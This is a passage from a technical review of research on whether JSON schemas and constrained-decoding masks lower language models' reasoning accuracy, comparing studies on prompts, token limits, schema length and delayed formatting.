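On 20 November 2024, .txt (also written dottxt) published a reply, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*, which argued that the losses came from a badly designed comparison. The company sells software for constrained generation, so it had a commercial interest in the question.

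The main objection was that the prompts were unequal. Kurt found that a JSON-mode prompt given to Llama-3-8B for Last Letter included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't mention JSON, the fields or what the tool was. The prose prompt specified the layout of the answer. Kurt also disputed that JSON mode is a form of masking, describing it as a product of training that guarantees nothing about the output.

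The other objection was about the parser. Tam and colleagues had Claude 3 Haiku extract the final answer from each response, so that an odd layout wouldn't count as a reasoning error. Kurt rescored one set of Llama's recorded prose answers to Last Letter. A strict search pattern found the correct answer in 35% of them, Claude in 57%, and a more flexible set of patterns in 61%. The strict pattern missed answers such as "e-S-S-E".

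This is a good argument for developers to use structured output, which makes the second model unnecessary. It is a weaker argument against the accuracy comparison, because a lenient parser is the right choice for measuring reasoning, and on this sample parsing the prose answers with Claude gave slightly fewer correct results than parsing them with Kurt's own patterns.

Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama-3-8B with better prompts. For Last Letter, the new prompt described the JSON layout and included a worked example with four names, like the test questions, whereas the original examples had only two. A mask enforced the layout, which put the reasoning first and limited it to 250 characters. Accuracy was 78% with the mask and 77% without it on GSM8K, 77% and 73% on Last Letter, and 44% and 41% on Shuffled Objects.

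Kurt concludes that structured generation improves performance. But Last Letter has only 150 test questions, so a 4-point lead is six questions and could easily be chance. The results are better evidence that the mask did no harm than that it helped.

A short response on the discussion page of *Let Me Speak Freely?* objected to the baseline. With the prose prompt Kurt had examined, Llama scored 57% when the prompt included a worked example but 78% when it simply asked for step-by-step reasoning, about the same as the 77% Kurt reported for JSON. The choice of prose prompt changed the score by about 20 points, far more than the mask did.

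### An independent rerun

*Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (Castillo, 2024) repeated the .txt experiment a few weeks later and extended it to GPT-4o-mini. Castillo accepted most of Kurt's criticism but noticed that, on GSM8K and Last Letter, Kurt's supposedly unstructured condition also showed the model JSON examples and asked for JSON. On those tasks, Kurt had therefore compared JSON with and without a mask, while Tam and colleagues had compared JSON with prose.

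Castillo rewrote the prompts so that the unstructured version asked for reasoning in plain text followed by "ANSWER:". Llama-3-8B then scored 80.0% on GSM8K with the unstructured prompt and 79.5% with JSON, and it scored slightly higher with JSON on the other two tasks. The large losses that Tam and colleagues had reported for this model disappeared with fair prompts.

GPT-4o-mini gave a different result on one task. The table compares prose with JSON enforced by OpenAI's constrained decoding, with no worked examples in the prompt and with three:

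| Task | Prose, no examples | JSON, no examples | Prose, three examples | JSON, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.3 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 93.0 |
| Last Letter | 87.3 | 87.3 | 92.0 | 93.3 |
| Shuffled Objects | 95.1 | 89.8 | 92.7 | 65.9 |

On Shuffled Objects, the accuracy loss was 5 points without examples in the prompt and 27 points with them. Castillo tried further changes to the prompt but could not close the gap. Accuracy also fell with JSON mode and function calling. Function calling had produced many malformed outputs without examples, so it evidently didn't enforce the layout strictly, and a mask is unlikely to be the whole cause of the loss.

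Castillo advises developers to test both formats on their own tasks. That seems right, because the same prompts and formats made no difference on two tasks but a large difference on the third.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, looked at whether a model's training affects how well it performs under a mask. They tested 11 open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on non-mathematical tasks. Five were base models, trained only to continue text, and six were instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow requests.

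On SQuAD, the model answers a question about a passage, and its output counts as correct if it contains the right phrase. All six instruction-tuned models did worse when a mask forced them to output JSON, and their average accuracy fell from 70.7% to 62.4%. The scoring may exaggerate this loss, since a wordy prose answer has more chances to include the phrase.

On SQuAD, the mask raised the scores of two of the five base models that Schall and de Melo tested, Llama (from 42.5% to 59.6%) and Mistral (from 64.7% to 71.5%). The other three lost between 17 and 34 points, and the average fell by 10 points. These results are less favourable than Schall and de Melo's statement that base models often benefit from the mask. A mask can evidently help a base model that would otherwise ramble, but the results don't support a general rule.

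The effect on instruction-tuned models also depended on the task. In a test of factual accuracy in short biographies, five of the six models scored higher with the mask, although four of those five also stated far fewer facts. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, four of the six lost about 4 points or less, while Llama and Phi-3 lost 12 to 13 points.

One of their experiments is relevant to Kurt's complaint about prompts. When they applied the mask but kept the prompt written for prose, Mistral's base model fell from 71.5% to 4.6% on SQuAD. Most of the instruction-tuned models lost a few points or none, and Llama's lost 1.2. A poor prompt can therefore greatly lower a model's score under a mask, but the size of the drop varies widely between models.

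One experiment is evidence against always putting reasoning first. When Schall and de Melo added a "thinking" field before the answer on SQuAD, accuracy fell in all 11 models, and Phi-3 dropped from 63.2% to 36.8%. They suggest that the models struggled to reason and follow the format at the same time. However, SQuAD involves finding a phrase in a passage, which needs little reasoning. The normal limit on SQuAD outputs was also only 64 tokens. If that limit applied here, some models may have run out of space before they reached the answer.

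Schall and de Melo attribute the losses to lower model confidence. On questions that a model answered correctly in prose but wrongly in JSON, they found that it usually gave the first token of its JSON answer a lower probability. This fits the idea that the mask pushes models away from the wording they would otherwise produce. But they looked only at questions where the JSON answer was wrong, and confidence would probably be low on those questions whatever caused the error.

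### No detectable effect in 43 of 48 scenarios

The most systematic of these studies found little effect on a stronger model. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o on eight datasets, with output in prose, JSON, XML and YAML. The prose and structured prompts had the same two parts, reasoning and then answer. The researchers also varied the instructions by asking the model to approach the problem as a chef, a detective, a judge or an artist.

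To compare prose with a format, they used McNemar's test, which considers only the questions where the two conditions disagree. If b questions are correct only in prose and c only in JSON, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above about 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Yuan and colleagues combined the results across the different instructions, ran a similar test for the effect of the instructions, and assigned each case to a causal diagram. The diagram shows whether the format, the instructions, both or neither affected the answers.

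The format had no significant effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. These scenarios are 24 pairs of dataset and format, each judged at two significance levels. The format had a significant effect in two pairs at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one, and in three at the 10% level, where chance would produce about two. YAML raised accuracy on Last Letter from 94.0% to 97.7%, so not all the effects were harmful.

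This is good evidence against large, general losses in GPT-4o, but it doesn't show that the format had no effect. Suppose that, out of 200 questions, the model answers 14 correctly only in prose and 6 correctly only in JSON. JSON then lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points, but the statistic is 64 / 20 = 3.2, which is not significant. Combining several sets of instructions makes the test more sensitive, but small datasets remain a problem. One of the eight datasets had only 40 questions, and its difference between 25% accuracy in prose and 33% in JSON did not count as an effect. The most informative results come from two sets of 1,782 statements about credit decisions, where each format's accuracy was within about 2 percentage points of the accuracy in prose.

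Yuan and colleagues chose the format themselves, so any reliable difference in accuracy would be a causal effect even without the causal diagrams, which don't make the test more sensitive. The diagrams add information about the instructions, but they can't show how a format changes the reasoning because the analysis covers only final answers. The main experiments set the format only through the prompt, so they can't measure the effect of a mask.

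Results for other models were less reassuring. GPT-4.1, a newer model than GPT-4o, fell from 98.5% in prose to 85.9% in JSON on Shuffled Objects, the task on which Castillo had found a loss with GPT-4o-mini. The reasoning model o3 stayed at or near 100% in every format. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 84.1% to 60.3% on GSM8K, even when Yuan and colleagues counted only the questions for which it produced valid JSON. Kurt and Castillo had found no such loss with the slightly older Llama-3-8B, but their prompts included worked examples in the required format. Yuan and colleagues' JSON prompt for Llama did not include a solved problem.

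Format restrictions may hurt accuracy on Shuffled Objects because the model has to track every swap. If it writes fewer intermediate positions in a JSON field than it would in prose, it will lose track more often. None of these experiments tested that explanation.

These studies also don't establish what causes the loss. The request for a format might change how the model approaches the problem, the mask might force it to produce unlikely text, or a weak model might be unable to handle the format and the problem together. Kurt's rerun mainly varied the mask, Yuan and colleagues mainly varied the prompt, and the strictest condition in Tam and colleagues' study changed both. Separating these causes requires experiments that change one at a time, which *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) and *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) set out to do.

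## Experiments that separate the prompt, the decoder and the model's capacity

Three studies from 2026 vary the suspected causes of the accuracy loss one at a time. In April, Lee and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and switched the mask on and off. In June, Hengxin Fan's *Capacity, Not Format* compared a long JSON schema with a prose prompt that asks for the same steps. In October, Nguyen and colleagues fixed both the prompt and the required format, then added different kinds of constraints. The results suggest that asking for a structure reduces accuracy more than masking does, but Fan did not test masks, and a fourth study found the opposite.

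### The same prompt with and without a mask

Lee and colleagues tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed ones on competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). The models answered either freely or in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Every format put the reasoning before the answer, so the layout did not make the model answer before it had reasoned.

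In the main test, each open model ran with and without a mask on a prompt that described the format and included two worked examples. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. The request, the mask or both had a significant effect (McNemar's test) in 39 of the 72 combinations of six models, three tasks and four formats. The request had a significant effect in 36 of those 39 and the mask in 15, including 3 where only the mask did.

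The table gives the average accuracy of free answers across the three tasks, and the change in percentage points when the model had to use a format. The averages also include prompts without the worked examples or the description of the format.

| Model | Free answer | Format requested | Format requested and masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
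| Olmo-3.1-32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |

Masking lowers accuracy more than average when models do mathematics in JSON. The six models lost an average of 6.6 points on this task without the mask and about 11 with it. SmolLM3-3B lost 11.9 points without the mask and 22.8 with it, while Olmo-3.1-32B and Nemotron did about equally well either way. Lee and colleagues call the decoder's contribution minor, which is fair for the whole set but not for a small model doing mathematics in JSON.

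Unreadable outputs don't explain the losses in accuracy. Masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% for free answers. Lee and colleagues gave credit for correct answers even when the layout was wrong, and they used a language model to grade the mathematics. Their first scoring program had missed correct answers inside markup, which made the average loss on mathematics look like 10.1 points instead of 6.6.

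A format may interfere with reasoning by changing its length. Of about 110,000 structured answers, 71% were shorter than the free answer to the same question, typically by around 160 tokens. Correct free answers most often became wrong when the structured version was much shorter or much longer. This is only a correlation, and difficult questions might cause both the change in length and the error. Each answer was also a single random sample, so some would have changed on a second run of the same prompt.

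### The newer closed models

Three of the four closed models showed no average loss when the prompt asked for a format. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano each gained 2.5. The older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2. With JSON masks, Haiku gained an average of 1.6 points and Grok gained 4.3.

The gains came mainly from the logic puzzles, where GPT-5.4-nano scored 13.5 points higher when asked for JSON. Lee and colleagues read 100 puzzles that GPT-5.4-nano had solved only in a structured format and 100 that Grok had solved only that way. Most of the free-form answers to these puzzles contained real reasoning errors, so the reasoning field may have prompted more careful work.

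GPT-5.4-nano did badly under masks for formats other than JSON. Its score on mathematics in XML fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with valid-but-wrong placeholders, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", instead of doing the calculation. With the same prompt and mask, the older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7%, while GPT-5.4-nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the newer model's structured output mainly on JSON. Whatever the reason, a mask for an unfamiliar format can reduce accuracy by far more than the 1.6-point average.

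### Recovery from a second pass

If accuracy falls because the model reasons and formats in the same text, separating the two should help. Lee and colleagues tried this in two ways on the open models. One was two-pass generation, in which the model first answered a prompt that didn't mention a format, and a second call rewrote the answer in the required layout. Compared with a single formatted pass, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points.

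The other method let the model write private reasoning before its formatted reply. It improved 43 combinations and worsened 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points. Some of that gain comes from reasoning for longer, so a better comparison is with a free-form answer that also follows private reasoning. Compared with that, none of the six models lost more than 3 points on average in mathematics.

Two-pass generation sometimes scored higher than the free answers it was meant to reformat, by 7 points for Qwen3-8B and 8 points for Olmo-3.1-32B on GPQA. Copying an answer into a new layout can't make it more accurate, so the second pass probably corrected some answers or supplied missing ones. The measured recovery therefore somewhat overstates the benefit of separating answering from formatting.

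A test on writing tasks gave a similar result for the second pass but not for private reasoning. Five models lost 4.8 to 15.7 points in judged quality when they wrote directly in LaTeX, and the losses were about as large after the researchers stripped out the markup. Reformatting in a second pass reduced the losses to between 0.5 and 7 points. Private reasoning didn't eliminate the losses and sometimes increased them.

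### A long schema and the same steps in prose

The two-part formats let the model reason freely within one field. Fan instead wrote a JSON schema with 25 fields, which is much closer to a reasoning template. The model had to restate the problem, classify it, estimate its difficulty, list the known and unknown values, choose a strategy and name likely pitfalls. For each step of the solution, it had to give a description, an operation, inputs, a result, a unit and a check. The schema ended with three fields for verification and one for the final answer.

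As a control, Fan wrote a prose prompt of similar length that asks for the same sections in ordinary text. The difference between this prompt and "think step by step" measures the effect of prescribing the steps. The difference between the prose prompt and JSON measures the effect of writing those steps as data. Fan ran both on 100 problems from the hardest level of the MATH dataset, with these percentages correct:

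| Model | Free chain-of-thought | Prescribed steps in prose | Long JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | not reported | 44.0 |

The prose column is one of the few measurements of prescribed steps without a data format. The steps did not change Sonnet's accuracy, but they lowered Haiku's by 8 points and GPT-4o-mini's by almost 9. Writing the steps as JSON lowered Haiku's accuracy by another 28 points and GPT-4o-mini's by another 19. An equivalent XML schema lowered accuracy by similar amounts, so the drop is probably not specific to JSON.

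On the easier GSM8K, the long schema changed accuracy by no more than 4 points for any model. Single runs on other subjects gave mixed results. GPT-4o-mini lost 24 points on tracking shuffled objects and 19 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Haiku gained 15 points on MMLU-Pro's law questions but lost 13 on its physics questions. Fan suggests that going through the options one by one helps in law, while physics needs a continuous derivation.

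### How much of Haiku's loss was truncation

Haiku's collapse had a simple main cause. The limit on output was 2,048 tokens, and with the long schema Haiku hit it on 49 of 100 problems, 45 of which it got wrong. Fan then raised the limit:

| Condition | Token limit | Outputs cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free chain-of-thought | 2,048 | 0% | 88.7 |
| Long JSON schema | 2,048 | 49% | 52.5 |
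| Long JSON schema | 4,096 | 9% | 81.7 |
| Long JSON schema | 8,192 | 2% | 84.0 |

With enough room, the loss shrank from 36.2 points to 4.7. Fan also reports that no answers were lost to parsing, but when a response wasn't valid JSON, the program took the last number in the text as the answer. In a truncated solution, that number would often have been an intermediate result. Fan classed 20 of 35 failures by Haiku as omitted reasoning and inferred that the model had stopped its derivation early to fill in the fields, but many of those derivations may have been cut off instead.

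Token limits can distort a score this badly on easier problems too. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, changing only the token limit. Accuracy rose from 51.6% at 256 tokens to 92.0% at 512, while the share of truncated outputs fell from 59.2% to 3.0%.

GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even though none of its outputs reached the token limit, and raising the limit to 8,192 tokens increased its accuracy only from 34% to 36%. It also wrote more with the long schema than in free reasoning (852 tokens against 752), so the loss didn't come from writing less. Fan attributes it to "capacity competition", meaning that the model keeps track of brackets, quotation marks and field order with the same process it uses to solve the problem. The result is consistent with this explanation, but the model may instead have spent its tokens on restatements and checks and done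 less of the mathematics.

Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, on 133 competition problems from AIME. It solved 128 in free reasoning and 121 in JSON. It solved ten problems only in free reasoning and three only in JSON, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.092). A 4-point loss on GPQA wasn't significant either. Combining the two results gives p = 0.024, but Fan chose this analysis after seeing the data, and adding a third benchmark raises p to 0.17. With extended thinking, Opus reached 94.7% in JSON on AIME, against 96.2% for free reasoning without it. JSON may slightly reduce strong models' accuracy on hard problems, but this isn't enough evidence to be confident of it.

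### Shorter schemas and delayed formatting

Schema length made a large difference. Fan compared four versions on the same problems. The minimal schema had only an answer field, the light one added a field for reasoning, and the medium one had fields for an approach and a list of calculations.

| Model | Free | Minimal | Light | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 |
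| Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

With one free field for reasoning, no model lost more than a point of accuracy. As the schema grew, accuracy fell for every model except Sonnet. GPT-4o scored 17% with the minimal schema, which left it nowhere to reason. The other three models stayed near their usual scores, perhaps because they wrote out their working despite the instruction to give only the JSON.

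Fan tested delayed formatting by telling each model to solve the problem in natural language, then rewrite the solution as JSON in the same response. Haiku scored 82.0%, compared with 54.3% with the long schema and 89.0% with free reasoning. GPT-4o-mini scored 56.7%, compared with 37.4% with the long schema and 59.6% with free reasoning. Fan calculates that delaying the format recovered about 80% of the accuracy Haiku lost with the long schema and 87% of what GPT-4o-mini lost. GPT-4o scored higher with delayed formatting (58.3%) than with free reasoning (53.0%), possibly because the two-phase prompt was more detailed.

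However, the delayed version also used a much shorter schema. Its JSON contained a restatement, a list of steps and an answer, which is close to the medium schema. Haiku had no loss with the medium schema even without a delay, so shortening the schema may have been enough for Haiku. The delay probably did help GPT-4o-mini, which scored 56.7% with delayed formatting and 47.1% with the medium schema. These figures come from separate runs, so the 10-point difference is approximate.

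The schema in *Prove What You Can* left room for reasoning and did not reduce accuracy. The paper also describes a way to avoid tightening the format further, which is to have a program check each output and prompt the model again if the output is malformed. Only 34 of 4,085 responses needed this.

### Is "spare capacity" measured independently?

Fan argues that models with spare capacity can handle a long schema and models near their limits can't. Testing this requires a measure of spare capacity that doesn't depend on how well the model performs with the schema. Otherwise the explanation is circular, because Haiku's failure is the only evidence for the lack of capacity that is supposed to explain it.

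Fan first defines capability as accuracy in free reasoning on the hard mathematics problems. By that measure, Haiku (88.7%) and Sonnet (89.3%) are nearly equal, yet Fan puts them in different tiers, and their results with the long schema differed by 36 points. Fan's statistical test uses a better measure, each model's average accuracy in free reasoning on the other hard benchmarks. Higher scores on this measure predict smaller losses from JSON, with a rank correlation of 0.50 across 16 combinations of model and benchmark (p = 0.047). But these combinations come from only four models, so they are far from independent.

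The correlation rises to 0.67 if Haiku's score with 8,192 tokens replaces its truncated one. Fan rightly presents this as support, but it also means that Haiku behaves like a model with spare capacity once it has enough tokens to finish. Only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still show large losses. They are the less accurate models, but they are also older and come from a different company. Differences in how OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models to handle schemas could produce the same pattern.

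Fan also measures how many tokens a model needs in free reasoning. On 77 problems that both models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku used 665. This count doesn't depend on the schema, but it mostly shows that Haiku writes more. A wordy model reaches a token limit sooner even if it can easily reason and format at the same time.

When Fan later repeated the long-schema test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its scores in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic was serving the model. That may be right, but Sonnet's tolerance of the long schema still wasn't stable. If the model had started to write longer outputs, truncation could have caused the drop.

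Lee and colleagues' results don't show a simple relation with ability either. SmolLM3-3B was by far the weakest of their open models, but it lost less accuracy on average than either Qwen3 model when asked for a format. Its GPQA score was already below chance, so it had little to lose on that benchmark. "Spare capacity" may turn out to be a useful idea, but so far it mostly labels the difference between models that kept their accuracy and those that lost it.

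### Matched prompts with three kinds of constraint

Nguyen and colleagues had ten open models solve problems and used an eleventh, Qwen3-32B, only to extract answers. They compared masked and unmasked generation with the same prompt and required format, and averaged over several wordings. In one arrangement, the model reasoned inside a JSON field. In another, it reasoned in prose and then wrote a JSON object containing only the answer. The table gives percentages for GSM8K. "Readable" is the share of unmasked JSON outputs that a strict parser accepted.

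| Model | JSON, no mask | Readable | JSON, masked | Free reasoning, then masked JSON answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 42.1 | 58.7 | 71.8 | 77.8 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.6 | 28.5 | 63.4 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.3 | 96.7 | 88.3 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.7 | 62.6 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 61.0 | 82.2 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.8 | 98.6 | 90.6 | 91.8 |
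| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.2 | 98.2 | 91.9 | 93.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 76.7 | 98.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 |

Masking never lowered accuracy here, or in the matching comparisons on Last Letter and a harder version with eight names. Most of the large gains on GSM8K came from outputs that the parser would otherwise have rejected. Where the parser could read at least 98% of the unmasked outputs, masking added less than 2 points. The theorem that masking can't lower the chance of an allowed answer doesn't guarantee these results, because it covers only the answer after a fixed trace and the masks here also covered the reasoning field.

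The last two columns show how much reasoning inside JSON lowers the score when nearly all outputs are readable. Masked JSON scored 3.8 points lower on average than free reasoning with a masked answer. The drop was 12.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B but 2 points or less for the Qwen models with at least 4 billion parameters.

On Last Letter, some small models failed almost completely in JSON. With a mask, SmolLM3-3B scored 0.2% when it reasoned in JSON and 63.4% when it reasoned in prose, and Llama3-8B scored 2.0% and 71.0%. Both models did no better without the mask, so the mask didn't cause the failure. Kurt had got 77% from Llama-3-8B on the same task with masked JSON, using a prompt that contained a worked example, which shows how much such results can depend on the prompt. The effect of JSON also varied by model, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better in JSON (79.6%) than in prose (76.4%).

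### When the rule contains part of the answer

The largest gain from a validity constraint was 17.4 points, for Llama3-8B on Last Letter. The model reasoned freely and then gave its answer in JSON. With only a format constraint, its accuracy was 53.6%. Each question contained four names, so Nguyen and colleagues also required exactly four letters, which raised accuracy to 71.0%.

Their examples show two effects. In one output, the model found the right letters but wrote "H E N E" with spaces, which a simple program could have removed. In another, it listed o, y, a and a in its reasoning but answered "oya". With the mask, the answer couldn't end after three letters, and the model added the missing "a". The mask corrected a real copying error, using information that the designer had taken from the question. The range from 0 to 3 for the patient's total would work the same way, though it excludes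 less.

In a small test, the prompt asked four Qwen models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, but the mask allowed only substitutes such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". With the mask and prompt in conflict, accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. Nguyen and colleagues see the remaining accuracy as promising for filtering banned words. The drop also gives template designers a reason to match the permitted words to the requested ones.

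The reasoning constraint, which forced the model to begin with "Let's think step by step", had smaller effects. On GSM8K, the change ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 2.5 across seven models. On AIME 2026, three models gained between 1.1 and 2.4 points, but Qwen3.5-4B fell from 62.2% to 55.6%. AIME 2026 has only 30 problems, so this drop is about two problems per run. Random sampling is a less likely explanation because the drop is an average over nine runs, but the drop could still depend on those particular problems.

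### Why masking helps in one study and hurts in another

Lee and colleagues found a small average loss from masking, while Nguyen and colleagues found gains. Much of the disagreement comes from scoring. Nguyen and colleagues reject a correct answer if it is inside a Markdown code fence, so a mask that removes the fence raises the score. Lee and colleagues accept the answer with or without the fence, so removing it doesn't change the score.

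Verma found a much larger cost of masking for one model. The test used 200 GSM8K problems, five random seeds and three open models, with their thinking modes switched off:

| Model | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON requested and masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

Asking for JSON improved two models' accuracy and lowered the third's by 3.4 points. Masking then lowered the three models' accuracy by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points. Verma concludes that the decoder causes the loss, not the request. Lee and colleagues concluded the reverse. The Llama result is too large to dismiss. But Verma used one grammar and one inference engine, and an earlier comparison of masking tools on Mistral 7B showed that a poorly aligned mask can cause large losses by itself. Llama's result could therefore reflect this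 setup rather than masking in general. The figure for gpt-oss-20b is less certain, since Verma describes its masked runs as noisier.

Verma's first attempt seemed to show that asking for JSON changed the score by 27 points. But Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% on free answers because its thinking mode was on and most of its reasoning ran into the token limit. Verma noticed the error because the model normally scores about 92% on this test. A smaller error of this kind would have been much harder to spot, and other published comparisons might well contain one.

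Masking is most helpful when correctness depends on the format itself. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or writing a function call. One of the two masking tools raised average content accuracy from 77% to 99% for both Llama models. On the receipt task, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini had written prices as text where the schema required numbers, and masking eliminated this error. Masking didn't help when Qwen3-0.6B left out one of two function calls, because the schema allowed a single call. In another case, a model made both calls but filled an email body with "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

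### Two results for Haiku 4.5

Haiku 4.5 seems to be immune to formatting in one study and very sensitive to it in the other. The conditions were quite different, however:

| | Lee and colleagues | Fan, long schema | Fan, larger limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | Reasoning, answer | 25 | 25 |
| Token limit | 8,192 | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Problems | 500 from MATH | 100 from MATH, hardest level | Same 100 |
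| Free reasoning | 91.8 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| JSON, no mask | 92.9 | 52.5 | 84.0 |

The two studies agree when the schema is the same. Like the schema of Lee and colleagues, Fan's light schema had one reasoning field and one answer field, and Haiku did slightly better with it than in free reasoning. The light schema caused no loss on the same hard problems, so their difficulty can't be the main reason for the collapse. Most of the gap comes from a long schema combined with a short token limit. With only 100 problems, the remaining 4.7 points could come from the schema itself or from chance.

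This also limits Fan's objection to the claim that recent closed models are largely immune. Haiku's result shows that these models can fail with a long schema when they run out of tokens, but not that they lose accuracy with the simple formats Lee and colleagues tested. The only evidence from a stronger model is Opus's small losses on AIME and GPQA, neither of which is significant on its own.

### What causes the loss

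When a simple format puts reasoning before the answer, open models with up to 32 billion parameters lose accuracy mainly because the prompt asks them to reason inside that format. Lee and colleagues show this by holding the prompt constant, and Nguyen and colleagues find a similar gap between JSON and prose even when masking makes almost every output readable. Both find that letting the model reason freely first recovers most of the lost accuracy. Masking usually adds little further loss, but it can occasionally reduce accuracy severely, as it did for GPT-5.4-nano in XML and for Llama-3.1-8B.

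A longer template can lower accuracy in two other ways. It uses more tokens, so accuracy drops suddenly if the token limit is too low. A developer can detect this by counting truncated outputs and fix it by raising the limit. Prescribing the steps also lowered accuracy by 8 to 9 points in two of three models, even in ordinary prose. Fan didn't repeat the prose condition with a higher limit, so truncation may have contributed to Haiku's drop.

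Nobody has yet combined a mask with a schema that prescribes the reasoning in detail. Lee and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues applied masks to schemas with at most a reasoning field and an answer field, and Tam and colleagues had deliberately kept their schemas just as simple in 2024. Fan's schema prescribed the reasoning in detail, but no mask enforced it. A direct test for template designers would compare a long template with a mask, the same template without one, and the same steps in prose, with a token limit high enough that no output is cut off.

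## Reasoning freely first and filling the template afterwards

Lee et al. and Fan both recovered much of the lost accuracy through delayed formatting, in which the model reasons freely before following a structure. Three other designs build this delay into the decoding procedure. All three are more accurate than masking from the first token because they leave the reasoning to the model. As a result, the template's designer controls how the model reports its reasoning but not which steps lead to the answer.

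### Switching at delimiters

CRANE is the practical method that Banerjee and colleagues built on their proof that a grammar needs room for reasoning. The prompt uses instructions and worked examples to teach the model to put formal expressions between two delimiters, "<<" and ">>". The program turns the mask on and off as these appear:

```
mask ← off
repeat until the model signals the end:
    if the mask is off, pick the next token freely
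    if the mask is on, pick the next token that the grammar allows
    if the text now ends with "<<", turn the mask on
    if the text now ends with ">>", turn the mask off
```

A model may write several expressions on the way to its answer, and the mask applies to each one.

Banerjee and colleagues tested nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on GSM-Symbolic, a version of GSM8K with variables in place of numbers. The answer is a formula, such as `total + n2 - n1`. Besides the grammar, they enforced a validity constraint that excludes any variable the question doesn't define. These are averages over the nine models:

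| Method | Correct (%) | Valid formulas (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula only, no mask | 27.0 | 86.0 | 38 |
| Formula only, masked | 28.3 | 96.2 | 26 |
| Free chain-of-thought | 31.6 | 88.9 | 185 |
| CRANE | 36.7 | 93.7 | 196 |

CRANE scored 2 to 10 points higher than free chain-of-thought with every model. The scores are all whole percentages, so the test probably had about 100 questions, and the gain for any single model could be due to chance. The 600-token limit is also short for reasoning models such as QwQ-32B and may have lowered their scores.

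The average gain of 5.1 points is close to the 4.8-point rise in valid formulas, so much of the gain probably comes from repaired syntax. In one printed example, the free chain set up the formula correctly but wrote `start_hour_total_seconds()`, which the question doesn't define. CRANE wrote `end_hour - start_hour` in the same place.

Syntax mattered even more on FOLIO, a set of 203 logic problems that the model translates into formulas for a theorem prover. Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.0% with free chain-of-thought, 39.4% with a mask from the start, and 46.3% with CRANE. Masking from the start beat free reasoning because 86% of the masked translations compiled, compared with 57% of the free ones. The mask also left the model some room to reason, since the grammar allowed comments.

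### Switching once

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues proposed a simpler design in *Thinking Before Constraining* (January 2026), some months before their experiments with different kinds of constraint. The model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token, such as an opening brace or the token that ends the text. The program then applies a mask until the model has completed a small JSON object with the field "final_answer", at which point generation stops.

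They compared this with the prose condition from Tam and colleagues' study, in which Claude 3 Haiku extracted the answers. They kept the original prompts, which don't mention the "final_answer" field. The table gives percentages of correct answers without worked examples:

| Task | Llama-3-8B: prose, extracted | Llama-3-8B: one switch | Gemma-2-9B: prose, extracted | Gemma-2-9B: one switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
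| GSM8K | 74.7 | 77.9 | 86.5 | 86.9 |
| Last Letter | 70.1 | 69.1 | 56.8 | 65.9 |
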